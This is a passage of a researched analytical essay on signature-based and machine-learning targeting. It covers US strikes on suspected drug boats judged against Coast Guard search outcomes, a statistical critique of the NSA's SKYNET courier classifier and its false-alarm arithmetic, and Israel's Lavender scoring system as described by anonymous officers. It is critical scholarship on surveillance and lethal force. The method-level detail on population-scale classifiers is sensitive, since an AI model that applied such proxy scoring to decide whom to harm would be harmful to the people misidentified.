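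The study therefore gives no good reason to think that Maven caused the increase. Its data also don't support the claim by Maven's advocates that the software makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians. To test either view, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. In February 2024, however, a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for a series of strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

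## Strikes on suspected drug boats since September 2025

On 2 September 2025, the United States military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people aboard, whom the government accused of smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan cartel. The military has attacked suspected drug boats there and in the eastern Pacific ever since. By 27 October 2026, it had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat*. The 73rd disclosed attack, on 30 November, killed six more people and raised the total to at least 246, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports at least 249 deaths and at least 81 destroyed vessels.

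The campaign resembles the signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, but its errors should be easier to measure. Drone crews could not stop and search a man in the tribal areas of Pakistan, but the US Coast Guard has stopped and searched suspected smuggling boats for decades, and still does so in the waters where the military is now destroying them.

### How the military describes its targets

US Southern Command, which runs American military operations in most of Latin America, announces strikes on social media with a video and a short explanation that the boat was on a known smuggling route and that intelligence had confirmed it was trafficking drugs. Some announcements also mention the type of vessel. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, March 19, 2026* (2026) describes the target as a "low-profile vessel", a boat that sits low in the water to avoid detection. After attacking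 three boats on 30 December 2025, the command said the boats had transferred suspected narcotics between them and were travelling in formation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats*.

Some of these features are much stronger evidence than others. Few people have an honest use for a low-profile vessel, and seeing a crew hand over drugs at sea is close to observing the crime itself. A route is weaker evidence because fishermen and migrants may use the same waters. The undisclosed intelligence could be decisive, but outsiders cannot judge it. A spokesperson told CBS News that the command could not discuss sources or methods because of operational security (*1 killed, 2 survive U.S. strike on boat in eastern Pacific*). The command has not provided evidence that any of the boats carried drugs.

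General Francis Donovan, who heads Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that the military selects targets by their activity and also by whether the people aboard are members of a designated terrorist organisation. *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), the Lead Inspector General's quarterly report to Congress on the campaign of the same name, reports his testimony. The full list of these organisations is secret.

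Pentagon officials described a looser standard at a classified briefing on 30 October 2025, according to Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. In The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, Jacobs says the officials admitted they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. They said they did not need to identify individuals, only to show "a connection to a DTO or affiliate", meaning a designated terrorist organisation or an associated group.

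The military may have tightened its standard between October and March, or it may count anyone with a connection as a member. The difference matters because a connection is easy to acquire. In a fishing village where a cartel controls the harbour, the people who repair engines and sell fuel probably have one.

### Three properties in one word

The government calls the people it kills "narcoterrorists". The label combines carrying drugs, belonging to a designated group and being a lawful target, though each requires different evidence. A search can usually establish whether a boat is carrying drugs, but not whether its crew belongs to a cartel, since someone may take a single trip for the money. Being a lawful target is a legal status, and the law-of-war tests applied to the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen cover only armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, the government can generally use lethal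 force only against an imminent threat of violence.

The evidence that the first boat carried drugs was stronger than the evidence for anything else about it. According to Bertrand of CNN, Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversaw the strike, told lawmakers that the boat was going to transfer drugs to a larger vessel bound for Suriname. The military never located the second vessel. *Loose cartel ties justified first boat strike, official told lawmakers* (2025), a USA TODAY article republished by BRAVE MAG, reports that Bradley gave the lawmakers no documentation of drugs and said that follow-up strikes had sunk the wreckage, which might have contained drugs. But PBS's *Who is Adm. Bradley?* reports that even Representative Adam Smith, a leading critic of the strikes, acknowledged that there was probably cocaine on board.

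The evidence that the 11 people belonged to a cartel is harder to assess. Bradley said all of them were on an approved list of military targets, according to The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat*. That suggests the military knew more about them than Jacobs's general account of the campaign implies. But USA TODAY's sources said the military considered them legitimate targets because some had contact with cartel members.

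The size of the group also made a drug run less likely. Almost all the later strikes killed between one and four people. A government official wondered why a cartel would risk putting 11 people on a boat carrying drugs. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff told lawmakers in a classified briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking.

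The people aboard could have been trafficking victims and still have met the military's test. Victims necessarily have contact with the cartel members trafficking them, so a rule based on contact would flag both groups. The military's public criteria also include nothing that would count in a boat's favour, such as an unusually large number of passengers.

The official casualty figures don't reflect this doubt. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) cites two officials who said the Pentagon's unreleased report on civilian casualties in 2025 listed none from the boat strikes. The same report listed 153 civilians killed in that year's American campaign in Yemen. If officials treat everyone on a targeted boat as a narcoterrorist, they will count no civilians among the dead. The earlier rule for counting military-age men had much the same effect.

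### What the Coast Guard finds when it searches

Searching a boat shows what it is carrying. The Coast Guard reported the results of its searches from September 2024 to early October 2025 in a letter to Senator Rand Paul, which Malashenko (2025) quotes in *Fact Check*. The total below includes the Caribbean figures, which include the figures for Venezuela.

| Suspected smuggling boats | Stopped | No contraband | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
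|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Near Venezuela | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The Coast Guard's suspicions about cargo were therefore correct roughly four times out of five. A widely shared post reversed the numbers and claimed that 79% of the boats had nothing on board. That precision may be good enough for deciding which boats to search, because an innocent crew loses only some time. The Coast Guard did not use lethal force against any of the 212 boats. If the 81 vessels that the military has destroyed were like these, about 16 carried no contraband, and about 9 showed no sign of any federal crime.

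Putterman (2025) reports in *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* that the Coast Guard recorded a "drug disruption" in 59% of interdictions in the 2021 fiscal year and in 73% (91 of 125) in 2024. The Coast Guard did not explain what counts as a disruption. A separate review found that some of its records for 2021 to 2023 lacked seizure results or required documents.

There are good reasons to think the error rate is lower for the boats the military strikes. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told Putterman that people deciding whether to fire may demand much more certainty. The military may also have better intelligence about particular boats. And some apparently empty boats belong to smugglers who have thrown their cargo into the sea. A crew fleeing the Coast Guard off Puerto Rico in February 2026 did this, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard recovers 1 ton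 of cocaine after boat crew tosses drugs* (2026). The Coast Guard recovered 29 bales from the water, but if they had sunk, a search of the boat would have found nothing.

The error rate could also be higher because the campaign may change who still uses the smuggling routes. The Lead Inspector General cites experts who note that traffickers are moving drugs over land or in container ships instead. Suppose 100 boats match a signature and 80 of them carry drugs. If half the smugglers switch to other routes while everyone else continues as before, only 40 of the remaining 60 boats carry drugs. Precision falls from 80% to 67%, even though the signature is the same.

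The figures for Venezuela are also inconclusive because they cover only 14 boats. Finding three without contraband is compatible with a long-run rate of contraband-free boats anywhere between about 5% and 50%.

Whether the Coast Guard's results are a good guide to the military's errors depends on why the military destroys some boats and leaves others to the Coast Guard. From April to June 2026, the military struck at least 19 vessels and killed an estimated 56 people, while the Coast Guard carried out 25 interdictions and detained 45 people. If the military strikes only when its intelligence is unusually strong, the Coast Guard's results overstate the military's errors. If it mainly strikes boats too far from a cutter to be stopped, the results may be a fairly good guide. *Killing Spree*, a critical study by Isacson and Walsh from the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group,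 reports that Southern Command told the inspector general it could not publicly describe how it makes this choice.

Crews can stop boats in at least some cases. *U.S. Coast Guard Catches Three Cocaine Boats in a Day Off Cartagena* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes how the crew of the cutter Tahoma intercepted three boats off Colombia on 8 May 2026. Two stopped when ordered, and a helicopter crew shot out the engines of the third. Its occupants jumped overboard, so the helicopter crew dropped life floats to them. The Coast Guard detained everyone alive and seized about 2.8 tonnes of cocaine. On the same day, the military struck a boat in the eastern Pacific, killing two people and leaving one survivor.

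The most direct way to measure the military's precision would be to board a random sample of the boats it had approved for destruction. No such results are public, but in one disputed case a boat was searched before an alleged attack. In November 2026, Ecuadorian fishermen filed a lawsuit alleging that two armed drones from an American vessel had hit their boat in March. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026). If the fishermen's account is correct, whoever ordered the attack relied on a signature that a search had already contradicted.

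### Enough evidence to kill, but not to detain

By the October 2025 briefing, three people were known to have survived the strikes, and the United States had prosecuted none of them. Jacobs said officials admitted they did not have enough evidence to hold or try the survivors of one attack, either in the United States or in their home countries. Some of those briefed wondered whether the government needed more evidence to detain someone than to kill them.

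This doesn't show that the survivors were innocent. Criminal courts require proof that prosecutors can present openly, and a strike often destroys the cargo they would normally use as evidence. One official told The Intercept that the government would not expose secret sources to prosecute minor figures. Prosecutors may also have little interest in them. *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2026) quotes an agent who told the New York Times that the government considered such people dangerous enough to kill, but "so minor" that it would deport them if it captured them.

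Soldiers in a war may lawfully shoot enemies whom no court could convict, as a defender of the strikes could point out. Armies may also hold captured enemy fighters without convicting them of a crime. The Pentagon classified survivors as "unprivileged belligerents", meaning fighters not entitled to prisoner-of-war status. If it could not justify holding them even on that basis, its evidence that they were fighters was either weak or too secret to use.

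### The dispute over the law and the facts

The administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and is acting in self-defence, because the drugs they smuggle kill Americans. It relies on a classified Justice Department opinion. Kingsley Wilson, the Pentagon press secretary, said that military and civilian lawyers throughout the chain of command had approved the operations, according to *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear* (Olay, 2025). Wilson also said that "our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are", according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It "Absolutely" Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that interdiction doesn't deter cartels because they already expect to lose 2% of their cargo.

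Critics reply that smuggling is a crime committed for profit, not an armed attack, and that the people on the boats are civilians. Isacson and Walsh call the strikes murder under American law and extrajudicial killings under human rights law. They also find that the strikes have had little or no effect on the cocaine trade. Other critics say that fentanyl, which causes many fatal overdoses, usually enters the United States over land from Mexico, so sinking boats in the Caribbean would do little to prevent those deaths.

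After reading the legal opinion, the targeting criteria and the files on about 46 strikes, Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, described a "profound mismatch" between the opinion's assumptions and what the military was doing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon's internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. The files remain classified, so outsiders cannot check his assessment or Wilson's.

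Releasing the files would answer only Heller's second question, about evidence. If there is no armed conflict, a strike on a boat full of cocaine is still an unlawful killing unless the crew posed an imminent threat. If there is one, the government still has to show that the particular people aboard were fighters, and a "connection" to a cartel is not nearly enough to show that.

### The inspector general's review

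On 11 May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general opened a review of whether the military followed its established six-phase process for choosing and attacking targets in the strikes, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon watchdog evaluating US military's strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) lists the phases, which run from setting objectives and developing targets to attacking and assessing the results. A separate evaluation covers how Southern Command processes and shares surveillance intelligence. Both were still under way on 30 June.

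The inspector general's office started the targeting review on its own initiative and would not say when it would finish. The review will not examine whether the strikes are legal, according to AP's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). A finding that commanders followed the six-phase targeting process would not show that they hit the right boats, because they could complete every phase using a signature that is often wrong.

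Inspectors could best examine this in the final phase, assessment. They could ask how Southern Command finds out what was on a boat after destroying it, and compare its strike files with the Coast Guard's searches of boats that had looked equally suspicious. The memo that opened the review doesn't mention such a comparison, but it lets the inspectors revise their objective as they proceed.

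## SKYNET and the search for couriers in phone records

People wrote the signatures used for the strikes in Pakistan and the Caribbean, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to have a computer learn one from examples. Its SKYNET programme searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda's couriers. Al-Qaeda's leaders distrusted phones and sent messages by hand, so finding a courier might lead to a leader. The CIA had located Osama bin Laden that way, partly by studying a courier's calling patterns.

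Outsiders know the programme mainly from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides dated 5 June. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked them, and The Intercept (2015) published them with a report on a journalist whom the NSA had labelled a member of al-Qaeda.

The analysts had a few phones that they believed couriers used, and they wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They worked with *selectors*, the NSA's word for identifiers that pick out someone's communications. Here a selector was a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card. Selectors didn't match people one to one, because a man might have three SIM cards or a family might share one phone.

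The analysts scanned about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. This excluded any courier who had taken his phone to Dubai. For each selector they calculated about 80 features of calling and travel, such as the number of incoming calls per day and the number of different mobile phone cells it had used. Couriers moved between cells more than typical Pakistanis did. The analysts were looking for strangers whose habits resembled those of known suspects, so they didn't trace calls outwards from those suspects.

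The Intercept published a second NSA presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), which covers the wider programme. Analysts could ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they had called on arrival. They could also search for phones that only received calls, often had their SIM cards changed or were frequently switched off. Such habits could be a courier's precautions, but someone short of money may also change SIM cards to get a cheaper rate and wait for others to call.

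### From an average courier to a random forest

The analysts treated seven selectors as belonging to known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. They first averaged the couriers' features and scored every other selector by its distance from that average. In early experiments, they could set a threshold at which the miss rate and the false alarm rate were both between 10% and 20%. The method did much worse when they restricted the comparison to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to people from the United States or its closest intelligence partners, because couriers are harder to tell from their neighbours than from phone users in general.

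An average can also match none of the people it was computed from. One slide separates the couriers' phones into "remote" and "local" communications. If one kind of phone makes many calls and the other hardly any, the average is a moderate number of calls, which is typical of millions of other phones.

The analysts then tried a *random forest*, a set of many decision trees that each sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether a phone had used more than 40 cells in a month. If it had, the next might be whether it had made fewer than two calls a day. The computer picks the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else in the training data. It builds each tree from a different random part of the data and averages the trees' answers to get a score. A forest can learn that frequent travel matters only when calls are few, which distance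 from an average can't capture.

The table shows how the methods compared when the analysts set the threshold to miss half of the couriers. The last two columns apply each false alarm rate to all 55 million selectors, and the last one also assumes that 100 of them belonged to couriers.

| Method and training examples | False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision with 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
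| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.0002% |
| Distance from the average, all features | 20% | 11 million | 0.0005% |
| Distance from the average, outgoing features only | 43% | 23.7 million | 0.0002% |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| Random forest, known couriers and numbers from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% |

### What seven couriers can show

The analysts tested the forest by training it on six couriers and checking how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this until each courier had been left out once. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that all of them belonged to innocent people. That assumption has little effect on the false alarm rate, because if 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a one in six chance of including any of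 them.

The small number of couriers is a much bigger problem. It isn't possible to miss exactly half of seven, so the threshold was presumably near the middle of their seven scores. If the seven were a random sample of all couriers, a threshold at the middle score could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 18% to 82%, with 95% confidence. The false alarm rate is uncertain for the same reason. If the middle courier had travelled a little less and scored lower, the analysts would have had to lower the threshold to catch him, and many more innocent people might have been above it.

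The seven were also the couriers the NSA already knew about, and perhaps the easiest to find, rather than a random sample. The seven selectors may have belonged to fewer than seven men. If one man used two of them, the analysts would sometimes have trained the forest on one of his phones and then tested whether it could find the other.

The slides also give a *mean reciprocal rank* of 1/9.9 for the forest trained on known couriers. This is the average, over the left-out couriers, of 1 divided by the courier's position in the ranking. A courier in first place contributes 1, one in tenth place contributes 0.1, and one in thousandth place almost nothing. With seven couriers, an average of 1/9.9 means the contributions added up to about 0.71, so no courier can have come first. One courier in second place and another in fifth would account for nearly all of that total, even if the other five were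 far down the list.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of this test. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) quotes him as saying that if the NSA used the same records for training and testing, its assessment was "completely bullshit". This objection doesn't apply to the miss rate, because the analysts held out each courier in turn.

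The false alarm rate may also come from testing the forest on people it was trained on. The analysts trained it on 100,000 random selectors as examples of ordinary Pakistanis and reported results on 100,000 test selectors, without explaining whether these were different people. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* says the model was trained on six couriers and all of the ordinary users, then tested on whether it could find the seventh courier. If that is right, the forest had already been trained to classify those users as non-couriers and would rarely have flagged them. The false alarm rate among the remaining 54.9 million selectors would then be higher than 0.18%, by an unknown amount.

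Grothoff and Porup also object that a random sample breaks up ordinary people's social networks, while the couriers remain connected to one another. This matters if the analysts measured people's contacts only within the sample. But they could have calculated the features from complete phone records first, in which case sampling would not have changed them. The couriers' connections are a problem either way, because men who serve the same leaders may use the same roads and take the same precautions. That would make a courier from their network easier to find than one from a network the NSA has never seen.

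Ball later told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. This criticism is milder than Ball's earlier one and fits the slides better.

### The false alarm arithmetic

Even if the error rates were accurate, nearly everyone above the threshold would be innocent. If there were 100 couriers, even the forest with the lower false alarm rate, 0.008%, would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 innocent selectors.

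The number of couriers is a guess, but for any plausible number, most of the flagged selectors would be false alarms. At the lower false alarm rate, there would have to be 8,800 courier selectors in Pakistan for half of the flagged selectors to belong to couriers. If there were only 100, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million to reach the same proportion. The analysts couldn't have measured a rate that low with 100,000 test selectors, because a single false alarm among them is a rate of 0.001%, or 550 people in the whole population.

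A flag would still be informative, because at the lower rate a courier is 6,250 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged. The list might be useful to analysts who planned to spend an hour on each of its 4,450 phone records, 50 of which would belong to couriers. It would be an atrocious basis for killing people, because the other 4,400 records would belong to people who are not couriers.

Grothoff and Porup estimated that the program would flag 15,000 innocent people, because they applied the 0.008% false-positive rate to everyone in Pakistan. The NSA scanned only 55 million selectors, which gives an estimate of 4,400.

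George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, told them that the result also depends on whom the agency screens. Suppose 10,000 phones are within two calls of a known suspect, and 50 of the 100 couriers are among them. A forest with a 0.18% false alarm rate would flag 25 couriers and 18 other people, a precision of 58%. The second presentation lists this kind of contact among the signs of suspicion, so analysts may well have combined it with the forest. The real precision would probably be lower, because a suspect's cousins and business partners are more likely than a random Pakistani to make the same journeys as couriers. The averaging method had already done worse when the analysts chose a comparison group more similar to the couriers.

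### How travel patterns helped to choose the labels

The fall from 0.18% to 0.008% came from adding training examples. The analysts searched Anchory, an NSA store of intelligence reports, for reports from one office that contained the word "courier". They took the phone numbers from those reports and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

The word "courier" in a report is weak evidence that any particular phone number in it belongs to a courier. The number might belong to a courier's brother, his landlord or a man he telephoned once. Checking each number's owner would have been a sensible way to remove such people, but the analysts filtered them by travel instead. Travel was also one of the features the forest was supposed to use to predict who was a courier, so a proxy feature helped decide who received the proxy label.

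Suppose half of all couriers make long journeys, and the other half live near a leader and carry messages across town. The filter would tend to discard the local couriers, and the forest would learn to associate couriers with travel. If the analysts tested the model on couriers who had passed the same filter, it would do very well while missing half of the network. Ball made a similar point about the original seven, warning that the model would miss people who differ statistically from those in the training data.

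The 0.008% figure may be circular in this way, depending on which couriers the analysts used for the test. If they tested only on the original seven, the extra examples did help the forest find them, which the filter could not have guaranteed. If they also tested on the new examples, the filter guaranteed part of the improvement. The slides describe the reports only as additional training data, which suggests that the analysts tested only on the original seven.

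On that reading, though, the mean reciprocal rank got worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The seven contributions now added up to 0.5, which a single courier in second place could have supplied alone. The forest was better at keeping ordinary people below the threshold but worse at placing couriers at the very top, where an analyst would look first. The closing slide gives the 0.008% rate from the forest with the added examples and a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10" from the forest without them.

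### Existing surveillance as a measure of success

The analysts had no list of all the couriers in Pakistan, so they judged the forest on the full 55 million selectors by counting how many of the highest-ranked ones were already *tasked*, meaning that the NSA had chosen them for surveillance.

| Tasked selectors among the highest scores | Top 500 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.64 | 0.13 |
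| Random forest, known couriers | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers and numbers from reports | 21 | 6 |

Six in the top 100 is 46 times the number expected by chance, and luck alone would produce such a result less than once in a hundred million tries. The forest's ranking clearly had a pattern in common with the NSA's existing choices. On one slide, the analysts conclude that they are "on the right track".

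But being under surveillance is a poor proxy for being a courier. An expected 0.64 in 500 means the NSA had tasked about 0.13% of selectors. If that share refers to the same 55 million, it is about 70,000 selectors, far more than the number of couriers anyone would expect al-Qaeda's leaders to employ. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list of top hits included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist", all of whom counted as successes for the courier detector.

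The overlap could also have come from how the NSA chose its targets. If its analysts had often surveilled people because they travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, a random forest trained on travel would rank those people highly whether or not any of them carried messages. Similarly, two tax offices' models can agree because both learned from the same past penalties.

Adding the numbers from intelligence reports made such agreement more likely. People in those reports had already attracted the agency's attention, and some were presumably tasked. If the analysts left them in the ranking, the forest's apparent successes may have included its own training examples. Even if the analysts removed them, the forest had still been trained on the kind of people the NSA writes reports about.

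The other 479 selectors in the top 500 were not tasked, meaning that they were not already under surveillance. They could have belonged to couriers whom the NSA had overlooked or to innocent people who made unusual journeys. The analysts presented some of them as discoveries, under the heading "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". Under that approach, no selector could count as an error, because a tasked one would be taken as confirmation that the forest worked and an untasked one as a new lead.

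The measure also conflicts with the programme's purpose. The NSA wanted to find couriers it didn't know about, but a perfect detector whose top 100 were all unknown couriers would have scored zero. To learn whether the untasked selectors were leads or mistakes, someone would have had to investigate a sample of them using evidence other than their phone records. The slides report no such investigation. They do describe the findings as preliminary, and the overlap only as "hopefully indicative" of good real-world performance.

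### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide lists Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian who ran Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Grothoff and Porup call him the highest-rated target overall, but the slide ranks him only among people who had been to those two cities.

The slide lists Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and as an employee of Al Jazeera. He denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received tapes of his messages for broadcast. A man with a half-covered face handed him one in 2002, and someone left another at his office gate two years later. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who also interviewed bin Laden, in 1997, called Zaidan "a first class journalist" and said that by this standard any reporter who had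 spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect.

Whether the forest was wrong about Zaidan depends on which property mattered to the NSA. If the NSA wanted people whose movements might lead it to al-Qaeda's leaders, he was a good result. Bin Laden had considered this danger himself, and in 2010 he warned his deputies that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings. If the NSA wanted people who worked for al-Qaeda, Zaidan was a false alarm, unless it had evidence not shown on the slide. Phone records can't distinguish these cases, because a reporter who visits militants to interview them makes much the same journeys and calls as a man who visits them to collect orders.

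The slide also gives Zaidan a number from the government's database of suspected terrorists, so officials had probably opened a file on him before SKYNET ranked him. The file and the high score may then have seemed to confirm each other independently. But if officials had originally listed him because of his contacts with militants, both were based on his work as a reporter. The News International reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in his book *Nexus*, describes SKYNET as placing people on a list of suspected terrorists, but Zaidan seems to have been listed before SKYNET ranked him.

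Zaidan told The Intercept (*Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015) that he had published every interview he made and that American officials could have asked him questions at any time. He feared the label could get him killed, possibly by someone who would let the United States take the blame. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating legitimate reporting as evidence of terrorism could discourage such reporting, particularly in Pakistan, where journalists routinely interview militants.

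In August 2025 Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, appointed Zaidan as his media adviser. Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. He still held the post a year later, according to *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch* (Eyon, 2026). Neither his later career nor any past tie to the Brotherhood would show that he had carried messages for al-Qaeda.

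### Whether SKYNET chose people to kill

Grothoff and Porup suggested that the programme might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. They noted that drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. They also quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than the content of conversations. They inferred from the date "20070108" on one presentation that SKYNET might have been in development as early as 2007.

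That date, 8 January 2007, also appears on an unrelated NSA article in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, where it is the date of the agency's manual for classifying documents. It is therefore not evidence of when the programme began.

The number of deaths doesn't fit either. New America's figures, reproduced in *Drone strikes in Pakistan* (2014), add up to about 2,400 people killed from 2004 to the end of 2011. Zenko (2014) averaged three organisations' estimates and put the total by June 2014 at 2,878. The two counts use different sources, but together they suggest that roughly 500 people died between the start of 2012 and June 2014. The second presentation includes a travel report from November 2011, so some of SKYNET's tools were in use shortly before then, but the courier detector was still producing preliminary results in June 2012. Even if it had selected every later target and all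 of them had been innocent, it could not have caused thousands of deaths by June 2014.

No published document connects SKYNET's scores to a list of people to kill. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, questioned whether anyone had used them for targeting. The choice of couriers supports this doubt, because a courier may lead the people tracking him to someone more important, as bin Laden's did, and killing the courier would lose that chance. The second presentation also provides for a "human in the loop" to examine and prioritise the travel reports, and lists the courier models as one tool among many.

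Hayden's remark doesn't settle the matter, because it covers two ways of using metadata to kill someone. An agency can use a phone's location to find a man it has already identified from other evidence, or it can use the phone's activity to decide that he is a terrorist. SKYNET's courier models did the second kind of analysis.

Zaidan sued the American government to find out whether he was a target. His co-plaintiff was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air attacks in Syria. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's part of the case. The judge allowed him to cite the leaked slides but found it too speculative to infer from his presence in an intelligence database that he was also on a kill list (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*, 2018). The judge let Kareem's claim proceed, but an appeals court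 dismissed it in January 2021 (Klehm, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*, 2021). Neither ruling established how the government used SKYNET, and the NSA declined to answer detailed questions about it.

Just Security considers it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets by itself, and much more likely that the people who chose them had such analysis as one of several sources. That would be less alarming than an automatic kill list, but a weak score could still do harm. An officer who learns that a man "moves like a courier" may not know that about 99% of the people above the threshold could be innocent. He may then read an ambiguous drone video as confirmation, as the crew did when Zemari Ahmadi loaded water into his car in Kabul. Just Security also warns that relying on metadata could lead officials to treat a person's associations as a substitute for taking part in hostilities.

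If a score did contribute to a strike on the wrong man, the NSA would probably never learn of its mistake. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* argues that the agency almost certainly didn't receive corrections based on the results of strikes, because the CIA often lacked informants who could identify the dead and dismissed many of them as military-age males. Analysts could then use an innocent man's phone as an example of a militant's when training the next model.

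## Lavender and the label "Hamas operative"

Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to intelligence officers who used it, scored almost everyone in the Gaza Strip from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Like SKYNET, it searched a whole population for people who resembled known suspects. No published document links SKYNET's scores to a killing, but the officers who used Lavender said a high score and a male voice were often enough for the air force to bomb a man in his home.

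### What the claims rest on

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published in April 2024. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces it. Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find targets. The Guardian also reported their accounts, but its article, which Ednews reposted, explains that it got them from Abraham, so it is not independent confirmation.

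| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The army has a system that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, and officers set the threshold | A 2023 lecture and slides by "Colonel Yoav", head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of the six officers |
| A manual check found that it was 90% accurate | Anonymous officers |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One anonymous source who had worked with the data science team |
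| Officers lowered the threshold on days with too few targets | One senior officer, "B." |
| Officers checked only that a junior target was male | Anonymous officers, with details from B. |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two of the officers |

The lecture matters because the military has denied part of what it describes. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes a statement that the army doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. Yet Colonel Yoav had said that such a system helped to find the commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. The denial may depend on the word "identifies", since the colonel also said that people make the final decisions. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military described Lavender in June 2024 as a database for organising and cross-referencing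 intelligence, and stressed that being in it did not make someone a lawful target.

Later work adds detail, but much of it overlaps with the investigation. The international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published *Automating civilian harm* in June 2026. Rehak bases his analysis on publications, whistleblower interviews and internal documents, according to an account of one of his talks in Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026). Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports that the documentary *Naza*, named after a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, opened in Venice in September 2026 with testimony from 24 anonymous insiders. Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, so the 24 may include some of the original six.

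### From a list of names to a bombed house

Before the war, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer would cross-check the evidence that a man was one, then find out where he lived and when he was home. This was feasible for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. It did not know who most of them were because, B. explained, Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

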